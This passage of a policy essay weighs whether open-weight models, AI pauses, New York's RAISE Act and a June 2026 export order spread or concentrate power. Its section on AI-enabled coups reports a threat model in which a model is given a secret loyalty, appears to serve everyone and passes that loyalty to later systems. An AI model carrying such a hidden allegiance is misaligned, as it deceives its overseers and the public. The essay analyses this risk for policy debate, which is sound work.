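Using a different index, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that open models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026, and that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Open models are therefore roughly keeping pace with the frontier, much as Verdon hoped, but this measure doesn't show them catching up.

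A lag of a few months matters more when progress is faster. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. It also estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). If AI began to improve itself and the doubling time fell to one month, the same lag would mean tasks about 21 times as long (2^4.4). A steady lag keeps open models competitive only if progress doesn't speed up sharply, and Verdon and Buterin disagree about whether it will.

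These comparisons also leave out laboratories' unreleased models. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. This omission is serious for an argument about power, because a group that wanted to use a model to take control would have no reason to release it first.

### How much people use open models

Open models handle a large share of the AI traffic that outsiders can measure. In August 2026 they processed 56% of the tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, on Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that passes developers' requests to many models (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). Mozilla found that eight of the ten most-used models that month on OpenRouter, a similar service, were open-weight. Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was alone processing more than 40 trillion tokens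 a day (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*). That was twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March.

None of these figures is a share of all AI use, because people who use ChatGPT or buy directly from Anthropic don't go through a gateway. Open models also tend to be cheaper, so their share of tokens probably exceeds their share of spending. In *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026), Lambert calls all the available measurements "incredibly imprecise". But they are good enough to show that open models are a working alternative for many businesses, which is what he and Xu claimed.

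The suppliers of open models are concentrated in China, whose companies built seven of the eight open models in OpenRouter's top ten. In the week to 22 November, Chinese models, open and closed, handled 111 trillion of the service's 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. Open release has reduced customers' dependence on American laboratories, partly by shifting it to a few Chinese ones. Dependence on an open model's developer is milder than dependence on a closed service, because users can keep the weights they already have.

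### The same weights on unequal hardware

*Why "open" AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, a 2024 Nature paper by David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West, makes the best-known case against treating openness as a cure for concentrated power. It examines what an AI system needs besides a model: data, labour, software for building models, and computing power. A few companies dominate most of these, and the biggest also have the products and cloud services through which AI reaches customers. The paper concludes that openness lets outsiders inspect, reuse and extend a model, but doesn't by itself make power in the industry less concentrated. It can even help the large companies, because they can easily absorb the work of outsiders who build on their tools.

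Developers can download the weights of Muse Spark Open, for example, from Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms or from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and can adapt them with PyTorch, software that Meta created. The companies that run the largest clouds have quadrupled their capital spending since the release of GPT-4 in 2023, according to Epoch AI. In a survey reported by Mozilla, developers named infrastructure and computing costs more often than any other difficulty with open models.

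This matters for power because groups with identical weights can run very different numbers of copies. If each copy needs ten chips, a group with 100 chips can run ten copies, while a group with 1,000,000 chips can run 100,000, or 10,000 times as many. Publishing better weights improves every copy but doesn't change that ratio, even if open models fully catch up with closed ones.

The ratio is unimportant for many purposes. Ten copies may be enough for a small newspaper to search leaked documents. The ratio matters more when the two groups compete directly, for example to find flaws in each other's software or to run the experiments that lead to the next model. Open weights would therefore help citizens investigate a government or do without a particular company, but would help them much less in a direct contest with either.

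Advocates reply that openness can be worthwhile without equalising computing power. Seven hosting platforms offered Muse Spark Open on its first day, so a customer who has a dispute with one can move to another and keep the same model. Meta also says the model runs on two Apple Mac Studio desktops with the M5 Ultra chip. Developers with much less computing power can also follow the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's index, against 150 for GPT-5.

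This reply is convincing about dependence on a particular supplier but less so about the balance of power at the frontier, because followers reach a given level of capability cheaply only after someone else has shown how. Zuckerberg's essay defends distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, as an important part of how open-source AI works. Distillation would be harder for followers if the leaders stopped releasing their best models.

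### Misuse

The main objection to open release is that it also gives power to criminals and terrorists, whom the developer can't monitor or cut off. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models.

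The finding also gives advocates some support, because resold access lets some criminals use models even when their weights are kept secret. The centre added that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

Advocates also point out that defenders use the same models. In his August essay, Zuckerberg says Hugging Face relied on widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities while handling a security incident. He expects defenders to win in the long run because they will have more computing power and sometimes better models. For now they have a head start. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open model six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities. The British government's AI testing institute put the gap at four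 to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

A head start helps only if defenders finish their repairs in time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment with GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, and the web browser Firefox. Firefox's developers publish the code for some security fixes before users receive the update. The model was able to reverse-engineer those fixes and build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Attackers could do the same before users get the update. Faster updates would give them less time, but those depend on software companies and users as well as on AI.

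Biological weapons are a harder case, because immunity can't be distributed like a software update. Zuckerberg acknowledges the danger and wants tighter control of hazardous materials and faster development of treatments. He notes that criminals have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but rarely have, and says society should adjust its strategy if harmful examples begin to emerge. That plan would be reasonable for a closed model, because its developer can restrict it after a warning. Meta could withhold its next open model, but it couldn't recall the ones people already had.

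## Whether pauses, licences and compute controls concentrate power

A developer who keeps a model's weights secret can cut off criminals' access to the model, but no outsider can stop the developer from using it. Some researchers who worry about this reach the opposite conclusion to Andreessen and Verdon, that very fast progress could give a small group control before anyone else has the means to check it.

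### How speed could help a small group seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the danger in detail in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. A coup needs soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom can refuse to take part or warn others. If AI can do their work, the plotters no longer need their consent.

A president or chief executive could replace staff with AI systems that obey whoever is in charge. Someone inside a laboratory could also give a model a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve everybody but works for one person. If that model helped build later ones, it could pass the loyalty on to them, including to systems that an army adopts. Or a few people could keep the strongest model to themselves and use it for hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

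Davidson told 80,000 Hours that, by his estimate, the chips used to develop a superhuman system could run hundreds of millions of copies of it. A leader who secretly diverted 1% of that capacity would have the equivalent of a million very capable people plotting full-time. He also said that there were more than 200 successful military coups in the second half of the twentieth century. Few were in mature democracies, where soldiers are much more likely to refuse to take part, but he expects AI to weaken that protection.

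Davidson calls the speed of progress "a big risk factor". The first laboratory to automate its research would improve faster than its rivals, and a small lead could become a very large one within a year. This is the faster-than-exponential growth that Verdon doubts. In *Tom Davidson*, an interview with Gultasli for the European Center for Populism Studies, Davidson said there was perhaps a 50% chance of such an "intelligence explosion" within five years. He worries most about improvements in algorithms, because the public can see a new data centre but not a better training method. He also thinks a company might keep its best systems for its own research instead of selling them.

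Davidson said a coordinated pause might soon become "absolutely necessary", though he did not think the time had come. He wanted governments to have an international agreement ready because negotiating one would take a long time. He most firmly supports transparency about how companies train and test their models. He is wary of heavier rules because he thinks regulators stifled nuclear energy early in its development.

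Davidson is closer to open-source advocates on access to AI than many people who fear AI are. He wants developers to share dangerous capabilities with groups that can check one another. He suggested giving the best AI for political strategy to 100 of the developer's employees, 100 members of each party in Congress, and people in the executive, the intelligence services and the courts. Under his proposal, the armed forces and several of the developer's teams could have the strongest hacking tools, and nobody would get help with biological weapons.

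He told 80,000 Hours that people in AI safety had not been sympathetic enough to the open-source community, and that publishing GPT-4's weights might have greatly helped safety research. But his argument supports having two or three frontier projects instead of one. He does not think it supports having ten, or openly releasing superhuman AI. A second project is enough to inspect the first one's models for secret loyalties.

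Somebody would still have to choose the 100 employees and decide which capabilities to share. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, described a scenario in which a government takes over an AI company, declares the technology dangerous and leaves everyone else with obsolete models. Davidson found this worrying and expected that there would be many "very reasonable-seeming" grounds for restricting access.

### Critics outside the accelerationist camp

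Nora Belrose, who studies the inner workings of language models, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause could cause the sudden leap that Davidson fears. Chips and algorithms would keep improving while large training runs stopped. Once the pause ended, developers could use all those improvements at once, and one or a few AI systems might gain immense power very quickly. She also expected a pause to push research underground or into countries with looser rules. Replying to critics in the comments, she called a global pause "highly unlikely to happen" and said she would oppose one anyway.

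Scott Alexander's survey of the same debate, *Pause For Thought* (2023), adds that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, so a poorly enforced one would hold them back and help their less careful rivals.

Belrose's argument is strongest against a short pause that restricts only training. Governments could prevent some of the build-up by restricting chips as well, but that would require more surveillance and a more powerful enforcer. Her argument also does not show that the leap would favour one developer, since several might have stockpiled chips.

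How much weight the argument deserves depends partly on the risk of losing control of AI. In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), Belrose and Quintin Pope put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1%. Someone who thinks it is 30% might accept some concentration of power in exchange for more time.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, oppose nonproliferation policies, which try to keep powerful AI in few hands. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they expect AI to change society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They argue that if this is right, drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse. In slides for a World Bank event, Narayanan wrote that many of these measures need "a concentration of both corporate and government power".

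They also think nonproliferation would leave society badly prepared. If only a few organisations can use powerful AI, hospitals, banks and software companies get little practice in defending themselves against it. When the weights leak or another country catches up, the attacks arrive all at once. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, says that nonproliferation "relies on a single chokepoint". They prefer resilience, which means building many separate defences across society.

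Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to fund resilience. If that continues, they say, policymakers may have to take extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective. Their approach also needs time. Society can adapt to AI that spreads over decades, but it would have little chance to adapt if Davidson's intelligence explosion happened within a year.

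### What a European privacy law did to small firms

Restrictions on frontier AI are too recent for anyone to have measured their long-term effect on competition, but economists have studied other technology rules. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg examined the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began to enforce in May 2018. They tracked more than 27,000 leading websites and recorded which outside companies each site used for services such as advertising and audience measurement.

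In the week after enforcement began, websites' use of these suppliers for EU residents fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop the smaller ones, and the relative concentration of the market rose by 17%. Most of the increase came from suppliers that use personal data, and companies owned by Google and Facebook gained share.

A large supplier can gain market share without winning any customers if its smaller rivals lose contracts. Suppose it has 60 of 100 contracts and the rivals have the other 40. If the rivals lose 15, the large supplier's share rises from 60% to about 71% (60/85).

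The study supports the objectors on one important point, that a rule can favour big firms even if nobody has captured the regulator. Websites may have thought that a well-known supplier was less likely to get them into trouble. A hospital choosing an AI system could reason the same way. It would have the same reason to choose a well-known supplier under Verdon's preferred alternative to regulation, which is to make whoever deploys an AI system liable for it.

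However, the overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, and lasted only among advertising suppliers, which regulators scrutinised most. The GDPR also covered both small and large companies, in a market that many small suppliers had been able to enter. Frontier AI already has few competitors because training costs so much, so a rule could drive out fewer small firms. A larger share of web advertising also gives a company money and data, but not the means to carry out a coup.

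### Laws that exempt small developers

Lawmakers can also put most of the burden on the biggest firms. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the main threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Developers whose revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous year must publish safety protocols, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

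Smaller frontier developers still have to publish transparency reports. The law doesn't cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other people's models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk notes that the 10^26 threshold includes computing power used to fine-tune an existing model, so a startup that does a lot of further training on a very large open-weight model might have to publish reports too.

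The original act defined large developers by computing power, but an amendment replaced this with the revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The change helps a new company that raises enough money for one enormous training run but has few customers. It does less to guard against an AI-enabled coup, because a company that kept its best model for internal use might sell too little to count as large. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than a day's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

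The RAISE Act is good evidence that a safety law need not favour incumbents. It is weaker evidence about pauses and licences, because it does not require anyone to stop training or ask for permission. It would be harder to exempt small firms from those stricter rules, since a dangerous model is just as dangerous if a company with no revenue trains it.

### The order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to AI much more directly. According to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei to put the Fable 5 model and the related Mythos 5 under export controls, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. The government told the company to suspend access for any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States" (quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic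 Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which would explain how a trade rule could apply to employees in San Francisco. Anthropic said the government had cited national security but gave no specific details of its concern, according to Dawn's *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 models after US order* (2026). To be sure of complying, the company briefly disabled both models for all customers, including Americans.

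After the order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality. The Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the order the government's "most significant step to date" to restrict access to the most advanced models.

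*US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) suggested that the pause safety experts had wanted "may finally have happened". But the US order restricted the use of existing models and did not stop anyone from training new ones. Its terms would have let Americans at Anthropic and in the government keep using the models while foreigners could not. That is closer to the exclusive access described in *AI-Enabled Coups* than to the pause in the 2023 open letter.

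The objectors can fairly cite this case, because the administration decided by letter, without publishing its reasons, who could use two of the world's most capable models. The RAISE Act gives officials less of this discretion because it sets its thresholds in advance.

### A worked example of a pause

A simplified example shows how much the wording of a rule can matter. Suppose one developer is 8 months ahead of its followers, all the developers normally advance at the same speed, and a pause lasts 12 months. The table measures progress in months of normal work.

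| Rule during the 12 months | Leader's progress | Followers' progress | Gap at the end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No pause | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Nobody may train beyond today's frontier | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Nobody may train at all | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| The leader is exempt and everyone else stops | 12 | 0 | 20 |
| The leader is exempt and followers may train up to today's frontier | 12 | 8 | 12 |

Suppose the leading developer is 8 months ahead when a 12-month pause begins. If the pause stops only training beyond today's frontier, the followers catch up after 8 months and then wait for the other 4. If all training stops, the leader keeps its 8-month lead. If the leader is exempt, the gap grows to 20 months, and the same would happen if a state project took over the leader's model and continued developing it.

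The example leaves out unreleased models. If the leader secretly has a model 4 months ahead of its public one, and regulators set the limit at the public frontier, the followers end up 4 months behind instead of level. Secret training during the pause would widen the gap.

It also leaves out the computing power that developers already own. The leader could use its chips during the pause to run more copies of its existing model, and could restart faster afterwards. If it then advanced one and a half times as fast as the others, it would regain a 6-month lead within a year. A ban on new data centres could make this advantage last longer, because companies would keep the ones they had already built while newcomers could not build their own. Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would impose a moratorium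 on building them.

Assuming equal speeds helps the accelerationists, because the gap then stays the same without a pause. If the leader instead automates its research and advances three times as fast as the followers, then after 12 months without a pause it will have made 36 months of progress and they will have made 12, so the gap will have grown from 8 months to 32. Even a pause that exempted the leader would leave a smaller gap than that, if the exemption limited the leader to the normal speed.

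### Slowdowns meant to spread power

Some people want to prevent this sudden acceleration without stopping AI progress altogether. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi writes that the signatories of the open letter Pacing the Frontier mostly want AI to advance at least as fast as their opponents want it to, but want to avoid a much faster phase after that. He accepts that this would give some group a way to steer the technology, and that there are reasons to worry about such a group.

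The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, has published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making laboratories more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The United States and China would make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The economy would still roughly double every year. If the plan worked, AI would arrive later and more people would control it.

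Accelerationists reply that real rules will contain exemptions. Governments will want to keep their military projects going, and the leading companies will have the best lawyers and the most access to officials. A deal between the United States and China would be especially vulnerable, because each government would have a reason to exempt its own defence work and would police itself. In the worked example, a ban on training beyond today's frontier closes the gap, but exempting the leader widens it from 8 months to 12.

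The objection that slowing AI concentrates power is serious, but it is a prediction about who will get exemptions. New York exempted smaller developers, while the June order would have favoured Americans over everyone else. A control's effect on power therefore depends much more on its design and how much discretion its enforcer has than on whether it slows AI. Anyone who proposes a pause should be able to say beforehand which projects may continue and who can overrule its enforcers.
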